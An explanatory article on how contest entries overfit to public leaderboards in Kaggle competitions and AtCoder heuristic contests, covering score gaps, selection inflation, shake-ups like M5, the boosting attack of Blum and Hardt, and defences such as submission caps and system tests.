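# Overfitting to public instances in heuristic contests and machine-learning competitions

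## How a contest scores the same entry before and after the deadline

A score-based contest ranks entrants by a numerical score instead of marking their answers right or wrong. In a machine-learning competition, entrants build a model that makes predictions, such as which word a person speaks in a recording, and the score reflects how good those predictions are. In a heuristic contest, entrants write a program for an optimization problem, such as planning delivery routes, where finding the best possible answer would take too much computing time. The score reflects how good the program's answers are.

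An *instance* is a single test case, either an input to an optimization problem or a labelled example in a prediction task. The *scorer* is the program that turns an entry's output on an instance into a number. During the contest, entrants see their scores on a *public set* of instances and use those scores to decide what to try next. If they keep whatever raises the public score, their entries may come to suit those particular instances and do worse on others of the same kind, which is *overfitting*. Organisers usually address this by deciding the result on a *final set* of other instances, whose scores stay secret until the deadline.

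So an entry can have two scores, one public and one final. The *gap* is the public score minus the final score, so an entry with 85% accuracy on the public set and 83% on the final set has a gap of two points. Where a lower number is better, as with an error rate, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive gap always means the entry scored better on the public set. The *shake-up* is the change in entrants' ranks between the two leaderboards. A large gap need not produce a shake-up, since all scores may drop by the same amount, and tiny gaps can reorder the whole leaderboard when scores are close.

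### Kaggle: one upload, two scores

Kaggle is the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions. In its standard format, entrants receive a training set of inputs with their correct answers (the *labels*) and a test set of inputs without labels. They run their models on their own computers and upload a prediction for every row of the test set.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and describe how Kaggle scores submissions. Before anyone submits, Kaggle divides the test rows into a public and a private part and shuffles them together so that entrants should not know which part a row belongs to. The server scores each submission on both parts at upload but shows only the public score on the leaderboard. When the competition ends, Kaggle releases the private scores, which determine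 the winner. Because every submission has both scores, an organiser can later compute the gap between them even for early and abandoned submissions.

The reason for keeping a part secret is statistical. Write $L_S(f)$ for the average error of a model $f$ on a test set $S$, and $L_D(f)$ for its expected error on the whole population $D$ from which the test examples come. If $f$ does not depend on $S$, then $L_S(f)$ is a good approximation of $L_D(f)$, and the approximation improves as $S$ grows. An entrant who picks $f$ by looking at $L_S(f)$ breaks that condition. Nobody gets feedback from the private part before the deadline, so the error there can stand in for $L_D(f)$, and

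$$L_{\text{private}}(f) - L_{\text{public}}(f)$$

estimates how far the public score misleads. This is the gap as defined above, written for errors instead of accuracies. It is only an estimate, because both parts are finite and would differ a little by chance even for a model that no one had tuned.

How much the public and private scores differ by chance depends on how many rows the organiser makes public, which varies a lot. Roelofs and colleagues list the four competitions with the most submissions among those scored by plain accuracy. One on voting outcomes split about 499,000 rows in half. Two others, on insurance purchases and product images, made about 30% of the rows public. A speech-recognition challenge made only 2% public, with 3,171 recordings in the public set and 155,365 in the private set. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the standard error of the score is about 0.6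 percentage points on that public set and 0.09 on the private one. Two entrants half a percentage point apart on the public leaderboard could easily have been in the wrong order.

A weakness of the standard format is that entrants also have the private inputs. They lack the labels, but they can study the inputs or fit a model to their general shape. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that it was rare and had small effects. Some Kaggle competitions prevent this by giving out only a few example rows and swapping in the real test set when an entrant submits, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter of Packt's handbook for Kaggle entrants. One such "code competition" was ISIC-2024, on medical images. Entrants downloaded a test file with three placeholder rows and submitted a notebook (a document of runnable code), which Kaggle ran on the hidden images,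 as the project page *Submission & Leaderboard* explains. The Packt chapter also notes that time-series competitions do not split the test data randomly, but use different periods for the public and private parts.

### AtCoder: one program, sometimes two tests

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds its AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) 10 to 18 times a year. Each contest has one new problem and around 1,000 participants, who submit programs, as in Kaggle's code competitions. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a paper that turns past AHC problems into a test for AI systems, reports that AtCoder runs each submission on 50 to 300 hidden inputs and shows the score at once. The time limit is typically 2 to 10 seconds per input.

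AtCoder holds each entrant's program, so it can later run the program on inputs that did not exist when the entrant wrote it. It does something close to this in long contests, which last one to two weeks. During the contest, the leaderboard shows a public score that AtCoder calls *provisional*. Under the rules for AHC066, a long contest in 2026, AtCoder then runs each entrant's last valid submission on a larger set of inputs, the *system test*, which excludes every input used for the provisional ranking. The first contest in the series had the same rule, but its standings page at one point displayed the higher of each entrant's two scores, which would have defeated the purpose of the second test. AtCoder had to correct the standings and the ratings.

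To measure the gap for an AHC entry, one must first put its two scores on the same scale. The contest score is usually a sum over instances, and the system test of a long contest has thousands of them, so the totals are comparable only after each is divided by its number of instances. This is not enough for some problems. In ahc017, for example, an entrant's score on an instance was the lowest raw score that any participant achieved there, divided by the entrant's own. Under such a rule, one very strong rival can lower everyone else's score, so a drop between the two tests may not be due to overfitting. Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem.

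Short contests, which last about four hours, normally have no second test at all. The problem known as ahc006 shows what this means in practice. AtCoder (2021) ran it on 14 November 2021 for 240 minutes, under the title "Food Delivery". Each instance contains 1,000 delivery orders on a square map, and each order has a restaurant and a destination. The program must choose 50 orders and find a route that starts and ends at the office in the centre and visits each chosen restaurant before its destination. If the route has total length $T$, the instance earns

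$$\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{10^8}{1000+T}\right)$$

points, so a route of length 4,000 earns 20,000. The score of a submission is the sum over 100 instances, and it falls to zero if the program fails on any one of them. The highest score that an entrant obtains during the contest determines the rank, and the problem statement rules out a system test.

In ahc006, the public set is also the final set, so every entry has a gap of zero whether or not it overfits. An entrant who submitted ten variants of a program kept the best result, including whatever part of it was luck on those 100 maps. The test could also miss rare failures. A program that crashes on one input in 500 would get through 100 inputs without crashing about four times in five, whereas a second test of 2,000 inputs would expose the crash about 98% of the time. The ranking is still valid, since the same rule applied to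 everyone. But the winning score measures performance on 100 particular maps, and a fresh test would be needed to show that the winner wrote the best program for such maps in general.

Other AtCoder contests follow the same pattern. The *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* used 50 instances, counted the highest score and ruled out a retest. The rules for AHC067, AtCoder's next contest after AHC066, mention neither a provisional ranking nor a system test. A short contest can still include a system test, since an organiser who collects programs needs only computing time to add one. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), a two-day invitational final, included a system test on unused inputs.

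### What an entrant can see of an instance

Overfitting depends on how much an entrant can learn about an instance before the deadline. There are three degrees of exposure, which the labels "public" and "hidden" don't fully describe.

An instance is most exposed when the entrant has a copy of it and can score any program on it as often as they like. The entrant can study such an *open instance*, see exactly where a program does badly and test a hundred fixes in an afternoon. The practice inputs that AHC entrants generate on their own computers are open instances.

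Entrants learn much less about the 50 to 300 inputs used for an AHC provisional score. They never see these inputs and receive only a total score after each submission, then must wait before submitting again. They can still overfit by keeping changes that raise the total, but without knowing why those changes helped.

Entrants in a long AHC learn nothing from the system test inputs until the contest is over. Their decisions therefore can't respond to those inputs, which is why the inputs are suitable for judging the result.

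Kaggle's standard format does not fit these degrees neatly, since its entrants hold inputs without labels. The table sets the cases side by side.

| Instances | Does the entrant hold the input? | What score does the entrant see before the deadline? | Do they decide the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle, training set | Yes, with labels | Any number, computed locally | No |
| Kaggle, public part | Yes, without labels | One per submission | No |
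| Kaggle, private part | Yes, without labels (not in code competitions) | None | Yes |
| AHC, practice inputs | Yes | Any number, computed locally | No |
| AHC, provisional inputs | No | One per submission | Only where there is no system test |
| AHC, system-test inputs | No | None | Yes |

A *scorer call* is any evaluation whose result the entrant sees, whether it runs on the organiser's server or the entrant's laptop. Submission limits restrict only the calls on the server.

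### Generators and seeds

AHC entrants can make their own practice inputs because the official inputs come from a program, the *instance generator*. It builds an instance from random numbers, starting from a number called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same instance, so entrants change the seed to get a new one.

For each of the 1,000 orders in ahc006, the generator draws the coordinates of the restaurant and the destination uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to 800. If the two places are less than 100 apart, counting only horizontal and vertical travel, it draws that order again. The problem statement gives this full procedure, so any entrant could program it in a few minutes, but AtCoder usually provides a way to get the inputs without doing so. On its tool page for a more recent contest, AHC064, an entrant can enter a seed to get the corresponding input or download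 the inputs for a range of consecutive seeds at once.

Imajuku and colleagues report that, for the problems in their collection, the public and private instances come from the same tools that entrants receive. An entrant who tests a program on 10,000 fresh seeds is therefore sampling from the same population as the final set, and the average score has a tenth of the random error of an average over 100 provisional inputs. A serious contestant has little reason to use the provisional score to guide changes, except where it is also the final score. This protection against overfitting depends on the organiser keeping the official seeds secret, because an entrant who knew or guessed them could regenerate every hidden instance exactly.

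Kaggle entrants cannot generate more labeled examples with a program, because their labels record real events, such as what a customer bought or what a speaker said. They can set aside part of the training set and score their models on it as often as they like, but they reuse the same examples each time, and the scores become less informative as they base more decisions on them. Heuristic contestants are limited by computing time instead. A thousand inputs at two seconds each take more than half an hour if run one at a time.

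### Why AI entrants change the numbers

Compulsory waits keep the number of official submissions modest. A five-minute wait allows about 48 submissions in a four-hour contest, and a thirty-minute wait allows about 480 in a ten-day contest. People could in principle run far more tests at home, but having to think of and write each change has kept the number of different programs they try low.

AI systems do not face the same limit. In the experiments of Imajuku and colleagues, one language model wrote more than 100 programs per problem in four hours, and an agent that explored many candidates in parallel wrote about 1,000, a number they call unrealistic for humans even in a long contest. A later version of that agent won AHC058, a four-hour contest in December 2025, against 804 human participants. Sakana AI, which built the agent, counted 4,773 calls to language models during the contest,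 costing about $1,300 in total. The number of scorer calls can differ, since one model call may yield a program that the agent then tests on many instances, or no program at all. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, named the "overwhelming number of trial-and-error steps" as an advantage that humans do not have. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in the heuristic division of the 2026 World Tour Finals, a year after coming second.

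A system that calls the scorer thousands of times has thousands of chances to keep a change that scored well only by luck. The harm depends on which instances it uses. An agent that scores every candidate on the same 50 inputs can overfit to them within hours, while one that keeps drawing fresh seeds can test just as many candidates with much less risk.

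## Finding out why a final score differs from the public one

A gap between an entry's public and final scores has five common causes, and a contest can have several at once. An organiser who sees the leading entry lose two points will probably suspect overfitting, but separating the causes is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a larger final set reduces the effect of luck, but an entry that exploits a bug in the scorer will do just as well on it.

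| Cause | How it produces a gap | What an organiser would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | A finite set of instances is always a little easier or harder than average | Gaps in both directions, even for entries that nobody tuned |
| *Selection inflation* | The entrant keeps the best of many noisy scores, which tends to belong to a lucky candidate | The chosen candidate drops on new instances, while the candidates as a group do not |
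| *Adaptive overfitting* | The entrant uses earlier scores on the public set to decide what to try next on the same set | Public scores keep rising while final scores level off, so the gap grows during the contest |
| *Distribution shift* | The public and final sets contain different kinds of instance | Untuned entries have gaps too, which disappear on new instances of the public kind |
| Scorer defect | The scorer, or its list of correct answers, rewards something the organiser did not intend | A second, independently written scorer gives a different result, and there may be no gap at all |

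### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose an entry's scores on single instances have a standard deviation of $s$. If the $m$ instances in a set are independent draws from the same source, the entry's mean score has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean and the entry's true average over all possible instances. Using four times as many instances halves it.

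For accuracy, each row is either right or wrong. An entry that is right with probability $p$ has $s^2 = p(1-p)$, and the gap between a public set of $n_1$ rows and a final set of $n_2$ rows has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

For an entry with 85% accuracy in the speech-recognition challenge, which had 3,171 public rows, the standard deviation of the gap between the public and final scores is 0.64 percentage points. A one-point gap would be unremarkable, but a three-point gap would need an explanation other than chance. If each set had only 100 rows, the standard deviation would be five points.

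Roelofs and colleagues used a similar calculation to test individual Kaggle submissions. They took the number of mistakes a submission made on the whole test set and calculated how often a random split into public and private parts of the actual sizes would produce an accuracy gap at least as large as the one observed. On a test set of 200,000 rows, even a trivial systematic difference looks very unlikely to be luck, so an organiser should also ask whether the gap is big enough to matter. Tests of submissions that share one split are also not independent, even if there are thousands of them.

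The direction of the gap is also informative, but some summaries discard it. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) divided the absolute difference between each entrant's two scores by the range of public scores, and found an average of about 5–10% across Kaggle competitions. Because absolute differences cannot cancel out, chance alone would produce a positive average, so the average doesn't show how much of the difference came from overfitting.

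### Comparing entries on the same instances

The formulas above apply to a single entry, but contest rankings depend on the differences between entries. Since all entries face the same instances, a public set that happens to be easy raises every score, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The remaining noise comes from instances that suit one entry better than the other. If the difference between two entries has a standard deviation of $s_d$ across instances, the standard error of their average difference over $m$ instances is $s_d/\sqrt{m}$.

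When two classifiers are scored on the same rows, the standard error of the difference between their scores can be much smaller than that of either score. For example, if both are 85% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 4% of 3,171 shared rows, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. If each were scored on a separate set of 3,171 rows, the standard error would be 0.90 points.

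Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an example of both shared luck and close competition. Using submission files from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 200 teams, they split the 8,400 private rows into random halves 20 times. The scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose and fell together, apparently because the best models made mistakes on roughly the same photos. Blum and Hardt also compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private rows, using paired differences. After correcting for the number of tests, they could distinguish only the eighth and ninth from the first, so the other seven might have been just as good.

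### Why the best of many candidates disappoints

In a heuristic contest with 50 public instances and 2,000 final ones, an entrant might compare each new program with the same reference program on each instance. If the relative difference has a standard deviation of 10% across instances, the standard error of the average difference is 1.4% on the public set and 0.22% on the final set.

Now suppose the entrant tries 1,000 programs that are all exactly as good as the reference. About half will look better by luck, and a few will look much better. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$, the best of $k$ equally good candidates will on average appear better than it is by at most

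$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

For 1,000 candidates on 50 instances, this limit is 5.3%. If the candidates' errors are independent, the expected value is 3.24 standard errors, or about 4.6%. The winner's luck on those 50 instances doesn't carry over to the 2,000 final instances, where its expected advantage is zero, so the entrant should expect a gap of about 4.6 percentage points. The gap would appear even if the entrant had written all 1,000 programs before seeing any scores.

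| Equally good, independent candidates | Expected best, in standard errors | Inflation when choosing on 50 instances | Inflation when choosing on 2,000 instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds less than a percentage point. The number of instances makes a much bigger difference.

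Real candidates are rarely independent. When an agent changes one parameter at a time, its programs tend to find the same instances easy or hard. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 4.6% in the example to about 1.4%. At a correlation of 1, all candidates have the same error, so choosing among them produces no inflation.

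Candidates also differ in quality, so a high score is usually partly deserved. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ among the candidates and the noise has a standard error of $\sigma$, both normally distributed, then the expected real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the candidates' true performance and the error in their public scores both have a standard deviation of 1.4%. Of 1,000 independent candidates, the one with the best public score would then appear about 6.5% better than the average candidate but actually be about 3.2% better. The search would have helped, although the public score would exaggerate the benefit.

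In Kaggle's RSNA-MICCAI brain-tumour competition, $\tau$ seems to have been close to zero. Entrants had to predict MGMT promoter methylation, a chemical change in the tumour's DNA, from MRI scans. Bönisch and Losaria blame the contest's very large public–private differences on its small number of samples, about 310, and report that scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions. A follow-up, *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, trained a range of models for the same task and tested them on data from elsewhere. The performance of about 80% of these models did not differ significantly from guessing. If the scans contain no usable signal, the leader of the public ranking got there by luck.

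At the other extreme, the candidates may differ so much that noise rarely changes which one wins. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of *hyperparameters* (the settings that control how a model learns) in each run. They then checked whether the combination that scored best on a separate validation set also scored best on the test set. It did in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but in only about 12% of those on MRPC, a much smaller language dataset.

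Choosing on the test set raised the test score on every benchmark. But for 20 of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark in Fregonara and colleagues' main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs. They also mention an explanation from earlier work for why test sets remain reliable after so much reuse, which is that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions. Thirty candidates is far fewer than the thousands that an AI agent may try, but a repeat with 100 settings on one benchmark gave a similar result.

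### Overtuning: when selection makes the entry worse

An inflated score is misleading, but the entrant may still have chosen the best candidate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often selection does real damage by reanalysing seven public collections of hyperparameter searches. Every setting in these collections had a validation score, which guided the choice, and a score on separate test data.

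As a search goes on, the setting with the best validation score changes from time to time. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the leader after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ the error of a setting on new data. Schneider and colleagues define *overtuning* as

$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

or how much worse the current leader is than the best of the leaders so far. An overtuned search had a better setting in first place at some point and then replaced it with one that only looked better. To compare searches, they divide this loss by the largest improvement over the first setting that any leader achieved. A value of 1 means that the search has lost everything it gained.

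About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the overtuning value was above 1, meaning the search ended with a worse setting than the first one it tried. These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which the search never improved the test score by more than 0.001. The runs used random search or a fixed grid, where earlier scores don't influence which settings come next, so the losses came from selection alone.

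Overtuning was almost absent in one collection but occurred in more than half of the runs in two others. Schneider and colleagues looked for the reasons in one of these two, with 14,400 runs of 500 settings each. The odds of overtuning were roughly half as high with datasets of 5,000 examples as with datasets of 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages a setting's score over many splits of the data, reduced the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. More trials raised the odds, but the effect levelled off, as the slow growth of $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ would suggest.

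A method with a larger gap can still choose better settings. In one set of experiments, the search randomly re-split the data for each setting instead of using the same split throughout. When each setting's score came from a single split and measured how well the model ranked positive examples above negative ones, re-splitting increased the gap but led to settings that did better on the test data. The correlation formula predicts this increase, because separate splits make the settings' luck more independent. An organiser who compares two entrants' methods by the size of their gaps could therefore prefer the worse one.

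### Telling adaptive overfitting from selection

In practice, entrants take the program with the best score, try variations of it, keep the best of those and repeat. Each new program inherits choices that scored well on the same 50 instances, so its score can be inflated even before the entrant selects it. The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ no longer applies, because it assumes that the candidates do not depend on earlier scores.

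An entrant who has saved every candidate can distinguish selection from adaptation by scoring them all on new instances. If selection is the only cause, the average gap between public and new scores is about zero, and the inflation is concentrated in the candidates with the highest public scores. If the average gap grows from the early candidates to the late ones, the search has been adapting to the public set. Roelofs and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across a whole contest by plotting public against private accuracy to see whether later submissions improved on the public set but stagnated on the private one.

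Public scores can also improve more than private ones because the two test sets differ. In Kaggle's Optiver contest, entrants predicted closing prices of Nasdaq stocks. Bönisch and Losaria show that public errors fell almost to zero over time while private errors fell only slightly. They interpret this as overfitting to the public leaderboard. But the private scores used market data from after the submission deadline, so changes in the market could explain some of the difference.

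Adaptive search can also be worth its extra risk. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two forms of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which settings are worth trying. Both forms were slightly more likely to overtune than random search, but they lost less when they did, and one of them found settings that did better on the test data. Schneider and colleagues also summarise a study by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which larger validation sets reduced the inflation from selection, but inflation from adaptive search could persist.

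### Distribution shift and defects in the scorer

To rule out distribution shift, an organiser needs new instances from the same source as the public ones. An instance generator makes this easy. In a contest on the platform AIcrowd, where the instances are small neural networks with random weights, the organisers score each submission on 50 public and 50 private networks and check how closely the results agree. According to a forum reply, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, they then rerun each team's selected submissions on a newly generated set. With the 10% noise of the earlier example, the gap between average scores on two sets of 50 would have a standard deviation of two percentage points, so comparing public and private scores in this way can detect only large problems.

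Shift is harder to avoid where the data come from measurements or simulations. *Open Polymer Challenge* (2025), the organisers' report on a Kaggle competition, describes an example. About 2,000 teams predicted five properties of polymers from their chemical structure. Early in the contest, the organisers found that entrants were using leaked test data, so they had to produce new test sets while it was running. One of the properties was the glass transition temperature, at which a hard polymer softens. It averaged 102.9 °C for the 95 polymers with that label in the public set and 179.8 °C for the 166 in the private set. Based on the reported spreads, the standard error of the difference is about 15 degrees, so the averages are about five standard errors apart, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

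The organisers had already corrected one mix-up between kelvins and degrees Celsius, and they checked whether a conversion to Fahrenheit could explain the new difference. That conversion multiplies values by 1.8 and adds 32, but matching the means and spreads of the two sets required multiplying by 1.3 and adding 46. The check is rough because the sets contain different polymers, but it is evidence against a simple unit error. The organisers traced part of the shift to how they had calculated the labels. They had fitted a curve to each polymer's simulated density as it cooled, which often gave a higher temperature than the usual method of fitting two straight lines.

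The winning team added an offset of 0.5644 standard deviations to its predicted temperatures. According to *Open Polymer Challenge*, such corrections relied heavily on probing the public leaderboard. The offset also moved predictions in the right direction on the final set, because the private labels were higher still, although one would normally expect an adjustment made this way to fail there. To the extent that the high temperatures came from the curve fitting, the offset helped the model match the labels without improving its description of polymers.

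Exploiting a defect in the scorer differs from overfitting because the gain can carry over to the final set. Suppose the scorer for ahc006, the delivery problem, had failed to check that a route visits each restaurant before its destination. A program that ignored the rule would find shorter routes on the 100 official maps and on any 2,000 new ones. With no suspicious gap between the public and final scores, the organiser would have to inspect the routes or score them again with a separate program that enforces the rule.

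### Why a large shake-up does not prove overfitting

Changes in rank are an even less reliable sign of overfitting than score gaps, because they depend on how closely the scores are packed. If 1,000 teams are spread evenly over two percentage points, a team whose score moves by 0.3 points relative to the others will gain or lose 150 places, and noise of that size is common. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason.

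Kaggle's M5 competition had one of the best-documented large shake-ups. Entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products. The public leaderboard was based on one 28-day period and the final ranking on the next, which ended on 19 June 2016. Bönisch and Losaria report that some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while others rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

They attribute this to "magic multipliers". Many teams multiplied all their forecasts by a number such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so it seemed reasonable to expect another rise. In June 2016 the pattern did not hold, and the inflated forecasts were too high. These teams had tuned to the public period, but this did so much harm only because the next period was different.

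*The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* (Ma and Fildes, 2021) tested models built after the contest and found that the ranking would have been unstable even without multipliers. Two of the models forecast the sales of each product in each store and added them up to get totals. They used the same learning method and took their input features from the winning solution. The *recursive* model forecast one day at a time and used each forecast as an input for the next day, while the *direct* model forecast every day separately. A third model forecast sales for 70 store departments and divided the results among products. The table gives the models' errors.

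| Model | Average error, public period | Average error, final period | Error on total sales, public period | Error on total sales, final period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursive, by product | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.213 | 0.537 |
| Direct, by product | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.565 | 0.188 |
| By department | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.368 | 0.277 |

The recursive model was the best of the three in the public period and the worst in the final one, and the direct model did the reverse. Leaderboard tuning is unlikely to be the reason, since both models took their features from the winning solution, yet one improved. For single products, both models had similar errors in both periods. The difference arose when the forecasts were added up, which mattered a great deal because the contest gave equal weight to sales at 12 levels, from single products to the total.

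If $e_i$ is the error for product $i$, the variance of the error in the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j).$$

Training reduces the first sum but does not account for the second. The second sum is small when errors cancel and large when many forecasts are too high on the same day. Ma and Fildes found that the correlations between errors changed from one period to the next. Of the three models, the recursive one had the lowest correlations in the public period, but in the final period it had the highest for most levels of aggregation.

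Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery", even though the test covers 30,490 combinations of product and store. The formula $s/\sqrt{m}$ requires independent instances, but these sales share the same weather, holidays and trends. For the totals, a 28-day period is closer to a single instance than to 30,490.

Shared errors also help explain why multipliers had so much influence. A 3% change is tiny compared with the daily variation in one product's sales but large compared with the variation in the total. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, 2021) likewise links the influence of these "magic numbers" to aggregation. One team that adjusted its forecasts with multipliers, chosen by judgement day by day, still placed second. The fourth-placed team, which used a variant of the direct model, was very surprised by its result because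 the method had performed poorly in the team's own tests on earlier periods.

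## What repeated scoring reveals and how to limit it

An entrant who responds to earlier scores can overfit much more than one who merely picks the best of many finished programs. To see how much more, consider an entrant who has no model and never looks at the data. The public set has $n$ rows, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the only feedback is the share of labels that a submission gets right. Blum and Hardt show that such an entrant can still climb the leaderboard, using what they call a *boosting attack*:

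1. Submit $k$ lists of labels, filling in each list by coin flips.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half of the public labels right, and discard the others.
3. For each row, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the winning labels.

### Why the public score rises and the final score doesn't

A list of coin flips gets half of the public labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The lists that land above one half exceed it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Coin flips favour no row over another, so each public label on a kept list is right with a probability of about

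$$\frac12+\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 4,000 public labels, this is 50.6%. A single kept list is therefore nearly useless, but the entrant has about $k/2$ of them, and their errors are independent. On each row, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of the votes by $0.2k/\sqrt n$, while the standard deviation of that number is about $0.35\sqrt k$. The excess grows faster than the noise. Using a normal approximation for the vote, the expected public accuracy of the final list is about

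$$\frac12+0.225\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

as long as $k$ is well below $n$. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ with a probability of two thirds.

The entrant chose the lists without any information about the final set's labels, so the votes there are still random guesses and accuracy stays at about 50%. The entrant doesn't need to know which rows are public, because voting on the other rows does no harm.

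Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The public score became strongly biased, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. According to the formula, 1,000 submissions would bring public accuracy to about 61%.

A real attacker would start from something better than coin flips. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a code notebook, applies the attack to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle competition on predicting hospital stays. The test set had 70,943 rows, of which 30% were public. The attack starts with two sets of predictions and creates mixtures by picking between them at random for each row. It keeps the mixtures that beat the average score of the original two and combines those by vote. In this simulation, about 700 submissions moved an entry from around rank 146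 to rank 6. These ranks are only a rough guide because the real labels were not available and the notebook used simulated ones.

The same trick could work in a heuristic contest, even though entrants never see the official inputs. A program can compute a number from each input and use it to choose between two search methods, A and B. The entrant submits many versions with different random rules for choosing, keeps the rules that score above average, and has the final program follow their majority vote. Suppose A and B are equally good overall but differ by 2% on each input. With 100 inputs and 47 test submissions, the final program would pick the better method about 65 times. Its public score would rise by 0.3% with no real improvement, and in a short contest without a system test, that score would be the official result.

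### Lists fixed in advance and lists that depend on scores

Had the entrant written all $k$ lists before seeing any scores, the public scores would have been much harder to inflate. For one fixed list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the public score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ lists, the probability that any of the scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

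$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The table compares this limit with the attack for 4,000 public labels and 95% confidence.

| Submissions | Expected public score of the best random list | Expected public score after a majority vote | Largest error for lists fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 3.2 points |
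| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 3.6 points |

After 1,000 submissions, the majority vote scores 11 points above its true accuracy, three times the limit. That limit applies to $k$ fixed lists, but the majority vote depends on which lists the entrant kept, and there are $2^k$ possible selections. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the formula changes $\ln k$ to about $0.7k$, so the limit becomes of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same order as the gain from the attack. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on how many different sequences of responses the entrant could have received, and the better defences all reduce that number or make the responses less precise.

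An organiser who adds random noise to every score can reduce the error below $\sqrt{k/n}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives the best known error for $k\le n$ adaptive queries as about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. To keep the error constant, the test set would then have to grow with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers for many more than $n^2$ adaptive queries, which is 16 million for a test set of 4,000 examples.

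These results are for two possible labels. With $m$ classes, a guess is less likely to be right and a score says less about any one row. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst-case bias is at most of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{mn}},\ \frac kn\right\},$$

apart from further logarithmic factors. A contest with 100 classes is thus much harder to attack than one with two, at least while submissions are few compared with the number of examples.

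### Waiting times, caps and rounded scores

The simplest defence is to allow fewer submissions. In AHC066, AtCoder required entrants to wait at least 30 minutes between submissions. In its ten-hour final a year earlier, the wait was only five minutes, which allowed about 120 submissions (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). Other organisers set a daily cap, which has the same effect.

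A cap on submissions limits the damage but rarely removes it. The gain from the boosting attack grows with $\sqrt k$, so organisers must cut submissions to a quarter to halve it. Five submissions a day for 90 days would still allow a gain of 7.5 points on 4,000 binary labels. Heuristic contests are more vulnerable because they have far fewer instances. With 50 provisional inputs and the roughly 480 submissions possible in a ten-day contest, an entrant could use the mixing trick described above to find which of two equally good methods does better on each of about 48 inputs. AtCoder's protection in long contests comes mainly from the system test. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends ranking entrants in Kaggle-style contests only on examples for which the scorer never reported an accuracy.

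Submission caps also make honest work harder. An entrant limited to three submissions can't learn much about which changes help, and dishonest entrants can get around the cap by opening more accounts.

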